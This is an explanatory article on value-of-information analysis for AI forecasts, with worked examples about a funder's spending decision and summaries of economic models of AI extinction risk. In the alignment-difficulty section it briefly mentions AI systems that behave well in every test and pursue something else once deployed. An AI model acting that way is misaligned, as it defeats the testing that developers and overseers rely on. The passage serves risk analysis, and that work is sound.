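# Value-of-information analysis for AI timeline and risk forecasts

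## What it means for a forecast to be worth something

Value-of-information analysis is a method from decision theory for calculating the value of information (VOI), which is the expected gain in a decision's outcome from learning something before deciding. Health economists use it to judge whether a treatment needs another trial before a health service pays for it, and climate economists use it to calculate what a better estimate of future warming would be worth.

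The same analysis applies to forecasts about artificial intelligence. Researchers and forecasting platforms regularly publish estimates of when AI will reach some level of ability, how fast it will improve after that, and how hard it will be to control. Foundations, governments and AI developers read these estimates, and some of them pay for more. An analyst using VOI asks whether a more precise forecast would lead any of these readers to act differently, and how much better the outcome would be if it did.

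### The parts of a decision problem

The usual framework comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and Torsell (2024) summarises it in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. States are ways the world might be that a person cannot control and is unsure about, such as whether it will rain this afternoon. Outcomes are the things she ultimately cares about, such as whether she gets wet on her walk. An action determines which outcome she gets in each state. If she takes an umbrella, for example, she stays dry whether or not it rains.

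To turn this into a calculation, she needs a payoff for each outcome (a number measuring how good it is) and a prior probability for each state (the probability she gives it before learning more). The expected value of an action is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by the probability of the state that produces it. She takes the action with the highest expected value. Savage proved that, given a rich enough set of actions, anyone whose preferences meet a few coherence conditions chooses as if she were maximizing expected value.

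Kuwayama and Aldy (2022), in *Value of Science 203*, retell an example that James Quirk published in 1976. A farmer has a crop worth $50,000. She can harvest all of it today for $10,000, or split the work between today and tomorrow for $2,500 a day. Heavy rain tomorrow would stop the second day's work. Harvesting everything today leaves her with $40,000 regardless of the weather. Splitting the work leaves her with $45,000 if tomorrow is dry and $22,500 if it rains. If she puts the chance of rain at 10 percent, splitting the work has an expected value of $42,750, so she does that. At 50 percent, its expected value falls to $33,750, and she should harvest the whole crop today.

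### A result has to be able to change the action

Suppose someone offers the farmer a perfect forecast of tomorrow's weather, and she was already planning to wait. A forecast of sun wouldn't change her plan, so she would gain nothing from it. If the forecast is rain, she harvests today and saves $17,500. The forecast is valuable to her only because it might predict rain. In any decision, information has value only if some possible result would change what the person does.

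For Kuwayama and Aldy's farmer, the forecast is worth most, a little under $3,900, when she thinks the chance of rain is about 22 percent, because at that point her two plans look equally good to her. It is worth nothing if she is already certain of rain or of sun, even if she is wrong. VOI depends on the beliefs of the person deciding, so two people facing the same choice can value the same forecast very differently, and an overconfident one will undervalue it.

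In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved the general result that free evidence never lowers the expected payoff, and raises it only by changing which action is chosen. Torsell sets out the short proof in full. Someone who decides at once has to pick one action for every result an observation might have shown, while someone who observes first can pick the best action for each result. Her expected payoff is the average over those results, weighted by their probabilities. She can always do what she would have done without looking, so her average cannot be lower. It is higher exactly when no single action is best under every result. The proof assumes that the observation is free, that making it doesn't change the actions or payoffs, and that the person has one definite probability for each state.

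John Maynard Keynes asked in 1921 whether, of two equal probabilities, one ought to act on the one with more evidence behind it, and found the question perplexing. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher who died in 1930, gave an answer in a note first published in 1990. *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* proves that free knowledge raises the expected payoff unless it is irrelevant. The proof assumes that the decision maker can adjust her actions by any small amount, so every relevant fact changes what she does a little. If she has only a few actions to choose from, a relevant fact may not change her choice. The mathematician David Blackwell, in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), used a definition under which one experiment is more informative than another if it serves at least as well whatever actions and losses the user faces. For many pairs of experiments, neither is more informative in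 this sense, and the better one depends on the decision. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) gave the subject its working vocabulary, with terms for the value of knowing the true state for certain, the value of a sample, and the net gain of sampling, which is the sample's value less its cost. The Stanford engineer Ronald Howard then applied these ideas to engineering decisions in a 1966 paper, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*.

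Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract without knowing what the work will cost or what the lowest rival bid will be. The cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the rival bid anything from 0 to 2. The company's best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Howard then imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal either number. Learning the cost would add 1/96 to the expected profit, while learning the rival bid would add 27/96, doubling it. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, yet knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much, because the company can then bid just below its rival, or stay out if the price is too low. Knowing its own cost lets it do little more than adjust its bid. The value of perfect information is also an upper limit on the value of real research, so no accountant's study of the cost could be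 worth more than 1/96.

Howard concluded more broadly that measures of information based on probabilities alone, such as the one in Claude Shannon's theory of communication, are not enough for a decision maker, who also needs to consider consequences. Losing everything on the stock market and having whale steak for supper might be equally improbable, and news of either would then carry the same amount of information in Shannon's sense, even though their consequences differ enormously. A forecast can be highly informative, meaning that it greatly reduces uncertainty, and still have no VOI for the decision at hand.

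### Timelines, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty

Three uncertainties recur in arguments about how to respond to advanced AI, and each can serve as the set of states in a decision problem.

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability. People who seem to disagree about timelines sometimes just have different levels in mind, such as systems that can do most office work and systems that can run AI research unaided. A forecast could affect whether a foundation with an endowment for AI safety spends most of the money in the next few years or invests it and spends later.

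Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Some people expect this to take years or decades and others expect months or less, largely because they disagree about how much AI systems will speed up the research that improves them. A legislature might have to choose between strict rules that bind the most capable systems before anyone has built them and an agency that watches developments and writes rules as problems appear. The agency might do well if takeoff lasts ten years, but in two months it would hardly have time to draft a rule, let alone enforce one.

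Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. If the problem is easy, refining present training methods will be enough, but if it is hard, systems could behave well in every test and still pursue something else once in use, and nobody would yet have a method to prevent it. A company with a more capable new system has to choose between releasing it with the present safeguards and delaying release while its researchers look for better ones. The delay costs money, and it makes the system much safer only if the present safeguards would have failed. A timeline question has an answer on some date, at least once the forecaster has fixed the level of capability, but alignment difficulty is harder to define as a state because "hard" and "easy" mean nothing definite until the analyst specifies which method would have to work on which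 systems.

### A funder deciding when to spend

The foundation's choice can be simplified to two states and two actions. A funder assigns a probability of 0.4 to short AI timelines and 0.6 to long ones. She can spend her money now or save it. Payoffs are measured as percentage-point reductions in the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI. They are made up for illustration and are not estimates.

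| Action | Payoff if timelines are short (probability 0.4) | Payoff if timelines are long (probability 0.6) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend now | 10 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Save | 2 | 9 | 6.2 |

The numbers follow a common argument that saved money arrives too late to do much if timelines are short, but if they are long, it grows and the funder will know more about which projects deserve it. Spending now has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4 points, and saving has an expected value of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.2. So on her present beliefs she should spend now, by a margin of 0.2 points.

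The method does not require payoffs in money, so the funder's can be in percentage points while the farmer's are in dollars. Raiffa and Schlaifer suggested patients cured or hours spent on research as units for problems where money plays no part. When payoffs are measured in risk reduction, the funder also needs no further adjustment for her attitude to risk, because the average payoff is the quantity she cares about, the reduction in the overall probability of catastrophe. For example, a 0.4 chance of a ten-point reduction and a 0.6 chance of a four-point reduction together lower that probability by 6.4 points.

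If she learned for certain that timelines were long, she would save, and she would get 9 points instead of the 4 her present plan would give her. If she learned that they were short, she would spend now, as she already plans to. The reason to pay for a timeline forecast is the chance that it will lead her to save instead of spend.

This is different from good news about the plan she already has, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a report raises her probability of short timelines from 0.4 to 0.7. The expected value of spending now rises from 6.4 to 8.2, and she may well feel that the report has helped her. But she does exactly what she would have done without it, so the probability of catastrophe is the same as it would have been. The expected value rose because her money is more useful if timelines are short, but the report did not affect how long they are.

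She may still have been right to commission the report. She had to judge its worth before she knew what it would contain, and the VOI is an average over all the results it might have brought, including those that would have led her to save. A report can therefore be well worth its price when it is commissioned, even if it turns out not to change her decision.

A forecast's value depends on the payoffs as well as the probabilities. Suppose saving earned only 3 points under long timelines instead of 9, perhaps because the best projects need years of steady funding and cannot start late. Spending now would then be the better action in both columns. Even if the funder were as unsure about timelines as before, she would have no reason to pay for a timeline forecast of any quality to make this decision.

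## Calculating the value of perfect and imperfect information

Given her current beliefs, the funder's best action is to spend now, which has an expected value of 6.4 points. If she could learn for certain which timeline she faces, she would get 10 points under short timelines and 9 under long ones. Before learning the answer, she therefore expects 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 9 = 9.4 points. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the expected gain from learning the true state before acting, which for her is 9.4 − 6.4 = 3.0 points.

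Write p(s) for the probability of state s, and u(a, s) for the payoff of action a in that state. Then

EVPI = Σₛ p(s) maxₐ u(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ p(s) u(a, s)

where Σₛ means adding up over the states and maxₐ means taking the best action. Both terms use the same probabilities and payoffs. In the first, she picks the best action in each state and then averages. In the second, she has to average before she picks.

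No timeline forecast can be worth more than 3.0 points to her for this decision. To compare that with a forecast's price, she has to estimate how many points of risk the same money would remove if she gave it out as grants. If it would remove 4 points, she should not buy the forecast, however good it is.

### A study that can be wrong

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the value of a particular study or forecast that may be wrong. Suppose a study of AI timelines has two possible results, "short" and "long", and is right 80 percent of the time whichever is true. The funder will see a "short" result with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. Of that 0.44, 0.32 comes from cases in which timelines are short, so by Bayes' rule her probability of short timelines after a "short" result is 0.32 / 0.44, or about 0.73. She will see a "long" result with probability 0.56, and her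 probability of short timelines will then be 0.08 / 0.56, or about 0.14.

She then recalculates the expected value of each action with the new probabilities. The table also shows a weaker study, which is right 60 percent of the time.

| Study | Result | Probability of the result | Probability of short timelines after it | Spend now | Save |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | "Short" | 0.44 | 0.73 | 8.36 | 3.91 |
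| Right 80% of the time | "Long" | 0.56 | 0.14 | 4.86 | 8.00 |
| Right 60% of the time | "Short" | 0.48 | 0.50 | 7.00 | 5.50 |
| Right 60% of the time | "Long" | 0.52 | 0.31 | 5.85 | 6.85 |

With either study she spends now after "short" and saves after "long". The better study gives her 0.44 × 8.36 + 0.56 × 8.00 = 8.16 points on average, so its EVSI is 8.16 − 6.4 = 1.76. The weaker one gives her 6.92, for an EVSI of 0.52. If x stands for a result of the study and p(s | x) for the probability of state s after seeing it, the general formula is

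EVSI = Σₓ p(x) maxₐ Σₛ p(s | x) u(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ p(s) u(a, s)

A quicker way to calculate the 1.76 is to consider only the result that would change the funder's decision. Without the study, she would spend now, so it affects her choice only when its result is "long". There is a 0.6 × 0.8 chance that this result is correct and switching to saving gains her 5 points, and a 0.4 × 0.2 chance that it is wrong and switching loses her 8. The expected gain of 2.40 minus the expected loss of 0.64 is 1.76. For the weaker study, the expected gain falls to 1.80 and the expected loss doubles to 1.28, leaving 0.52. That is less than a third of the better study's value, although the weaker study is right three quarters as often.

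A high EVPI is a poor guide to which research to fund, because studies differ so much in quality. In *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999) give the example of a regulator deciding whether to allow dichloromethane, a solvent that may cause cancer, for decaffeinating coffee. The regulator is unsure how potent a carcinogen the solvent is and how much of it stays in the coffee. Certainty about potency would be worth four times as much as certainty about the residue. But potency is very hard to measure, whereas a chemist can measure the residue fairly well. With the measurement errors Hammitt and Shlyakhter assume, a study of the residue is worth about a hundred times as much as a study of potency.

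### Models too large to work by hand

The funder's problem has two states and two possible results, so the calculations fit in a small table. A model of a medical treatment may have dozens of uncertain inputs, each with a range of possible values. Analysts handle such models by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for every input, uses the model to calculate each action's payoff, and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst can then easily estimate EVPI by averaging the payoff of the best action in each draw and subtracting the highest average payoff that any single action achieves across all the draws.

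EVSI is much slower to compute because the funder's middle step, finding the expected value of each action after each result, requires its own simulation. In an outer loop, the computer generates a data set that the study might produce. In an inner loop, it draws thousands of input values that fit those data and runs the model on each one. Ten thousand data sets with ten thousand inner draws each require 100 million model runs. *Estimating the Expected Value of Sample Information* (Strong, Oakley and colleagues, 2015) cites one analysis that would have taken 7.5 days and another that would have taken 37.5 days.

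The nested method also gives too high an estimate if the inner loop is too short. With only a few inner draws, each action's average payoff depends partly on chance, and the highest average tends to be one that chance has raised. Strong, Oakley and Brennan (2013), in *Estimating Multiparameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information*, measured this error in a made-up treatment decision where learning two of the inputs for certain was worth about £248. A thousand outer draws with ten inner draws each gave an estimate of £352.

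Strong and his co-authors replaced the inner loop with a regression. For EVSI the method goes as follows:

1. Draw the inputs at random many times and run the model once on each draw, recording the payoff of every action.
2. For each draw, simulate one set of data that the study would produce if those inputs were the true ones, and boil it down to a summary such as the number of patients with side effects.
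3. For each action, fit a smooth curve that predicts the payoff from the summary.
4. Read off the curves' predictions for each simulated data set, take the highest, and average these over all the data sets. Then subtract the highest average prediction for any single action.

This works because each payoff from the first step equals the expected payoff given the data plus an error from everything the data leave unknown. The errors average out to zero, so a curve fitted to the points estimates the expected payoff without an inner loop. The method needs no more model runs than an ordinary sensitivity analysis, and many analysts already have those runs.

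In their 2015 test, Strong and colleagues valued a study of 60 patients to help estimate how often a new treatment causes side effects. The nested method gave a value of $5,569 per patient and the regression gave $5,580. With a million simulated data sets, the nested method took an average of 424,686 seconds, nearly five days, and the regression took 8.1 seconds. At that speed, an analyst can compare many possible studies. *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective*, for instance, reports values for 24 designs of a trial of an online weight-maintenance programme, from 3,000 simulated samples. *Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models* (Chávez and Henrion, 2013) uses a different shortcut, a straight-line approximation. *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of the expected value of sample information* (2019) keeps the nested structure but saves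 time by adding up the differences between successively finer approximations.

All of these methods require the analyst to state how likely each result would be in each state of the world. A statistician can do this for a trial of 60 patients, because the number with side effects follows a known distribution for any given true rate. For a report on AI timelines, somebody has to judge how often such a report would point to short timelines if they were actually long. The funder's 80 percent is such a judgment, and more computing power would not make it more reliable.

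### Why free information cannot lower the expected payoff

Good's theorem follows in a few lines from the EVSI formula. For each action a and result x, let

f(a, x) = Σₛ p(s) p(x | s) u(a, s)

Let f(a, x) be the part of action a's expected payoff that comes from cases where the result is x. Someone who sees the result before choosing expects a payoff of Σₓ maxₐ f(a, x), and someone who chooses without seeing it expects maxₐ Σₓ f(a, x). Let a* be the best action without seeing the result. For every x, f(a*, x) is at most maxₐ f(a, x), because a* is one of the actions the maximum ranges over. Summing over x, the first payoff is at least as large as the second, so their difference, the expected value of sample information (EVSI), is never negative.

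The proof makes strong assumptions. "Free" must mean that getting the information has no drawback she cares about, including delay. Getting it must also not change the states, actions or payoffs, an assumption that would fail if a rival AI developer learned of her forecast and sped up in response. She must have one definite probability for each state, maximize expected utility both before and after seeing the result, and update by Bayes' rule on something she learns for certain. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the theorem to evidence that shifts her probabilities without making anything certain.

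Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim and goes back to what the proof presupposes.

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had raised much the same question as Keynes. Ayer asked about evidence people already have, while the theorem seems to cover only new observations. As Torsell explains, Good replied that consulting one's own records is an observation too. By the same argument, the funder has as much reason to read a free published forecast as to accept a free new one.

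The theorem also doesn't show that her probabilities are accurate. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published two related arguments in 1931. By Torsell's account, in one she assumed that a bettor's probabilities match how often the events happen, and showed that over a series of bets a bettor with more evidence actually wins at least as much as one with less. In the other she dropped that assumption and showed only that the bettor with more evidence expects to win at least as much, by the bettor's own probabilities. EVPI and EVSI are also expectations calculated from the decision maker's own probabilities, so if these are badly wrong, the calculated value will be wrong too.

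### Overconfident forecasts

Suppose the funder had given short timelines a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.4. She would still spend now, and her EVPI would be only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points. The study that is right 80 percent of the time would be worth nothing to her, because she would keep spending even after a "long" result, which would lower her probability of short timelines only to 0.69. If the evidence really supported 0.4, her overconfidence would have led her to turn down a study worth 1.76 points, even if it were free.

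Overconfidence of this sort is common. Hammitt and Shlyakhter review experiments in which people gave ranges that they thought had a 98 percent chance of containing the true value. The true value fell outside those ranges 20 to 45 percent of the time. Physicists' error bars have been little better. When researchers compared old and new measurements of physical constants such as the speed of light, 10 to 40 percent of the new values differed from the old ones by amounts that the stated errors implied should occur only 2 percent of the time.

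Hammitt and Shlyakhter tested how much this matters for the value of information using 382 forecasts of American energy demand in 1990 that the Department of Energy published in 1983, 1985 and 1987. Each forecast had a low and a high value, and they assumed that this range was meant to have a 68 percent chance of containing the true value. They then imagined a planner whose only decision is to estimate demand, and whose loss is the square of her error. Perfect information would eliminate this loss, so her EVPI is the squared error she expects. If she trusted the published ranges and assumed normally distributed errors, her EVPI would be 1, with errors measured in the forecasters' own standard deviations. The squared error actually averaged 668. A triangular distribution, which some risk analysts like for its simplicity, gave an EVPI about 2,000 times too low because it rules out any error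 beyond the published range.

The 668 depends heavily on the 67 of 382 forecasts that missed by more than ten standard deviations, because squaring the errors gives large misses much more weight. Without those 67, the average falls to about 15, so the estimate from the normal distribution is still too low by a factor of about 15. Hammitt and Shlyakhter also tried a distribution with much longer tails, which gives more probability to values far from the centre. Its estimate was too low by a factor of almost 50 on all the forecasts and about 1.5 without the 67 worst. The 1.5 makes the method look somewhat better than it is, since earlier work had chosen the length of the tails to fit these same energy forecasts. The Department of Energy had also never stated what probability its ranges carried, and a planner with a different loss function would get different ratios. Even so, the forecasters'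 ranges were far too narrow, and anyone using them to decide whether to pay for better forecasts would have bought too few.

An overly narrow prior can make the calculated value of information too high as well as too low. Hammitt and Shlyakhter give two examples, each comparing an action whose payoff is certain to be zero with one whose payoff depends on an unknown quantity centred on zero. In the first, the uncertain payoff is linear in the quantity, so EVPI grows as the range of possible values widens, and overconfidence makes it too low. In the second, the uncertain action has a positive payoff only if the quantity is close to zero. Once the range is wide enough, the better choice is to reject that action, and widening the range further makes perfect information less likely to change that choice. Overconfidence then makes EVPI too high. For example, a funder might be considering a programme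 that will be useful only if advanced AI arrives within a few years of 2035. If her distribution is wide, she will probably reject the programme, and a forecast is unlikely to change her mind. Hammitt and Shlyakhter think the linear case is more common in risk analysis, where harm is often roughly proportional to each uncertain factor.

For many decisions about AI, a narrow timeline distribution will make further forecasting look less useful than it is. Suppose a forecaster gives a 98 percent chance that AI will reach some level between 2028 and 2032, and a funder would change her plans only if it came after 2035. According to this forecast, she has at most a 2 percent chance of learning something that would change her plans. But if the forecaster is no better calibrated than the people in the experiments, the chance that the date falls outside the range is 20 to 40 percent, though some of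 that chance belongs to dates before 2028. Hammitt and Shlyakhter recommend lengthening the tails to match the errors in past forecasts from the same field. Forecasts of distant AI capabilities have only a short track record, so the funder would have to use error rates from other fields and try several.

She should also be careful when combining different people's forecasts. Hammitt and Shlyakhter took 16 climate scientists' probability distributions for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Most were consistent with the usual range at the time, 1.5 to 4.5°C, but one scientist was sure that the warming would be no more than about 1°C. A Bayesian method that treats each expert's distribution as further evidence put all the probability between 0.7 and 1.0°C, the only values that nobody had ruled out. A simple average of the distributions kept most of the probability between 1 and 5°C.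 Averaging timeline forecasts similarly keeps the dates that only some forecasters take seriously, and these may be the ones that would change a plan.

### When a little information is worth nothing

A forecast from a perfectly calibrated source can still be too weak to be worth having. If a study is right 51 percent of the time, following a "long" result would gain the funder 0.6 × 0.51 × 5 = 1.53 points and lose her 0.4 × 0.49 × 8 = 1.57. She would do better to ignore it, so its EVSI is zero, as it is for any study that is right between 50 and about 51.6 percent of the time. Above that, each percentage point of accuracy adds 0.062 points to the EVSI.

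The funder has only two actions. Someone who could adjust her plans by any small amount would get some benefit from even the weakest study, but that benefit would be tiny. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. A weak signal changes the best action only slightly, and because the original action was already the best one available, a slight change gains almost nothing. For example, when the payoff falls with the square of the error, a signal that moves the best action half as far is worth a quarter as much.

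Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, set out the conditions for the nonconcavity. There are finitely many states and possible results. As the amount of information rises from zero, the probability of each result in each state changes smoothly, and the best action changes continuously, starting from a single action that is best whatever the result.

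The first exception they discuss is a tie. If saving under long timelines gave the funder 9⅓ points instead of 9, her two actions would both be worth 6.4 points, and any study that was right more than half the time would have some value. The other exception is evidence that is rare but conclusive. Suppose that if timelines are long, researchers have a 1 percent chance of finding proof of it, and that if timelines are short, no such proof can appear. Waiting for this proof is worth 0.6 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.03 points to the funder, and doubling the chance would double that value. The 51 percent study always gives her a result, but the result would never change her decision.

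If the first small amount of information is worth nothing and a larger amount is worth something, the marginal value of information must rise over some range. For the funder, one study that is right 51 percent of the time is worthless, but two independent ones are together worth about 0.012 points, because two "long" results are just enough to make her save. The marginal value can also fall and then rise. With studies that are right 60 percent of the time, the first is worth 0.52 points, the second adds 0.05, and the third adds 0.25.

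Radner and Stiglitz concluded that people will not buy information in small quantities. As its price falls, a buyer goes from buying none to buying a substantial amount at once. How general this is depends partly on how one measures the amount of information. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that the marginal value never rises under one natural measure but almost always rises somewhere under another. A funder who buys a one-in-ten chance of seeing the 80 percent study gets exactly a tenth of its value, 0.176 points, but if she spends the same money on a study so small that it is right only 51 percent of the time, she gets nothing.

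## Thresholds: how far a forecast must move to change the decision

The funder gives short timelines a probability of 0.4, so she spends now. Before paying for a forecast, she would want to know how far it would have to lower that probability to make saving the better choice. Two actions have equal expected value at the threshold probability, so crossing it changes the best action.

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived a formula for it to help doctors decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces the idea to a paper they published in 1975. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, C the cost of treating one who does not, and p the probability of disease. Treating is then better than not treating by pB − (1 − p)C, which is positive when

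p > C / (C + B)

If a drug helps a sick patient nine times as much as it harms a healthy one, a doctor should prescribe it whenever the probability that the patient is sick is above 10 percent.

For the funder, spending now corresponds to treatment and short timelines to the disease. Compared with saving, spending now gains her 10 − 2 = 8 points if timelines are short and loses her 9 − 4 = 5 if they are long, so her threshold is 5/13, or about 0.385. Her probability of short timelines, 0.4, is barely above that, so even the study that is right 60 percent of the time was worth something to her.

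Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added two more thresholds for a doctor who can order a test first. She should withhold treatment without testing below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test only between the two. For a free study that is right 80 percent of the time, the funder's two thresholds are 0.135 and 0.714. If the study costs as much as grants that would remove one point of risk, they narrow to 0.27 and 0.54.

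### Adding a hedge

Suppose the funder finds a third option, a hedge that yields 7 points whether timelines are short or long, such as a programme that trains researchers who can start work within months and continue for decades. Dividing her money between the first two actions would do worse. If half the money does half the good, an even split yields 6 points under short timelines and 6.5 under long ones, and whatever the probability of short timelines, one of the two original actions is at least as good as the split.

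With the hedge available, saving is best below a probability of 2/7 (about 0.286), the hedge is best from there to 0.5, and spending now is best above 0.5. At 0.4 she chooses the hedge.

| | Without the hedge | With the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Best action at 0.4 | Spend now (6.4 points) | Hedge (7 points) |
| Thresholds | 0.385 | 0.286 and 0.5 |
| EVPI | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Value of a study right 80% of the time | 1.76 | 1.16 |
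| Value of a study right 60% of the time | 0.52 | 0 |

The hedge is not the best action in either state, so someone who knew the true timeline would never choose it, and the expected payoff with perfect information stays at 9.4 points. But the hedge raises the expected payoff without information from 6.4 to 7, so EVPI falls by 0.6. A hedge and a forecast both protect her against acting on the wrong guess, so having one makes the other less valuable.

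The hedge reduces the value of weak forecasts most. A study that is right 80 percent of the time moves her probability to 0.73 or 0.14, both outside the range where the hedge is best, so either result would change her decision. A study that is right 60 percent of the time moves it to 0.50 or 0.31. At 0.31 the hedge is still best, and at 0.50 it ties with spending now, so she gains nothing from either result. Adding the hedge raises the accuracy a study needs to have any value to her from about 52 percent to more than 60 percent.

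A hedge can also make a forecast more valuable to someone who would not choose the hedge without the forecast. At a probability of 0.55, the funder would spend now whether or not the hedge was available. A "long" result from the 60 percent study would lower her probability to 0.45, where she would choose the hedge if she could but would still not save. The study is therefore worth 0.15 points to her if the hedge is available and nothing if it isn't.

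### Growth against the risk of extinction

Several researchers have calculated break-even points for much larger decisions about AI. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), considers a society that can use advanced AI to grow faster but might be destroyed by it. In his simplest model, each year of use raises consumption by a rate g and has a probability δ of killing everyone. A planner chooses how many years to run the AI. Another year is worth it as long as

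δ × v(c) ≤ g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption at the level c. For Americans today Jones puts it at about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000. He sets g at 10 percent, five times the long-run American growth rate. The break-even risk for starting at all is therefore 10/6, or about 1.7 percent a year. He tries annual risks of 1 and 2 percent, which he calls "completely made up", and they fall on opposite sides of it.

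People value a year of life more as they get richer, so even a planner who starts will eventually stop. How soon depends on γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1 (log utility), doubling consumption always adds the same amount of utility.

| γ | Years of use if the risk is 1% a year | Growth in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted | Years of use if the risk is 2% a year |
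|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% | 0 |

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, however high consumption rises. With Jones's numbers for γ = 2, an average American's utility is 6 today and would approach 7 as consumption grew without limit. A planner who could otherwise keep today's standard of living should therefore not accept a one-time extinction risk above one in seven, even in exchange for infinite consumption.

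The model can also be used to estimate the value of learning which risk is the true one. Suppose a planner thinks 1 and 2 percent are equally likely and must choose the number of years once and for all. With log utility, her best choice is about seven and a half years. If she could learn the true risk first, she would choose either 40 years or none, and her expected utility would be about 5 percent higher. With γ = 2, she would choose about 11 months, and learning the risk would add only 0.6 percent. The information helps this more cautious planner less because she would stop early even if she learned that the risk was 1 percent.

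Population size and the discount rate, which people often argue about, cancel out of Jones's condition. Future people lose their lives if the gamble fails but enjoy higher consumption if it succeeds, so giving them more weight raises both sides of the condition equally. Jones finds that planners with γ of 2 or more, who are otherwise cautious, may accept large risks if AI also lowers death rates, because extra years of life do not lose value as fast as extra consumption does. For someone who values every year equally, doubling everyone's remaining life would compensate for a one-time extinction risk of up to 50 percent.

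Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that a planner is much more likely to favour the gamble if risk aversion is no higher than 1. They warn that models of this kind base the extinction risk humanity should accept on a number that describes how individuals trade consumption between years. A commenter in the online discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* objects that Jones leaves out the main arguments against extinction and so greatly overvalues the risky options. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, added pauses to Jones's model, and in August 2025 he reported that a coding error had hidden cases in which a pause was the best choice.

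### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and asks what share of GDP to spend on making it safer. His baseline is a one-time extinction risk of 1 percent within ten years. Spending could remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He values a life at $10 million and ignores future generations. On these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade.

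The decision whether to spend anything at all has a threshold. Spending nothing is best if, for the first dollar, the value of the lives it would save is below a dollar. Jones approximates this as

ξ × T × WTP < 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years, and WTP is what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, as a multiple of annual GDP per person. In the baseline these are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, which multiply to 3. His full formula gives 4.2, so the extinction risk would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.24 percent before the best choice was to spend nothing.

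That break-even changes a lot with the other assumptions. Halving the value of a life doubles it to 0.48 percent. Counting one future generation as large as the present one, with lives worth twice as much, lowers it to 0.08 percent and raises the best level of spending to 29.5 percent of GDP. If spending could remove at most a fifth of the risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of that, the break-even rises to about 1.9 percent. Risk aversion does not change it, because Jones takes the value of a life directly from the figures American agencies use.

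Jones drew the parameters at random 10 million times and found the best level of spending for each draw. The average was 8.1 percent of GDP. The best choice was zero in 33.1 percent of the draws, at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent, and somewhere in between in the remaining 1.8 percent. The 8.1 percent average assumes that the planner knows the parameters before choosing a budget. A planner who doesn't know them must set one budget by averaging the benefits of spending over all the draws. Under Jones's distributions, the average benefit of the first dollar is well above its cost, so she should spend something even though zero is the best choice in a third of the draws. Better research into how well safety spending works has value to her because it might show that her best choice is zero.

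### When to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) first compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it, measuring the benefits in years of life. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. If the probability of failure is x, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so the break-even risk is 97.1 percent. If a successful launch added only 20 years to the 40, the break-even risk would be 33.3 percent.

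His general condition is

x < 1 − q₀m₁ / (q₁m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. To include a discount rate, one adds it to both death rates. The table shows what happens as Bostrom's further assumptions come in one at a time. The last column gives his best waiting time when the planner can also delay, for a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year.

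| Assumptions | Break-even risk, now or never | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life, no discounting | 97% | 9.4 years |
| Future discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch also twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years |
| Extra years of life also worth gradually less | Between 50% and 80% | 8.4 years |

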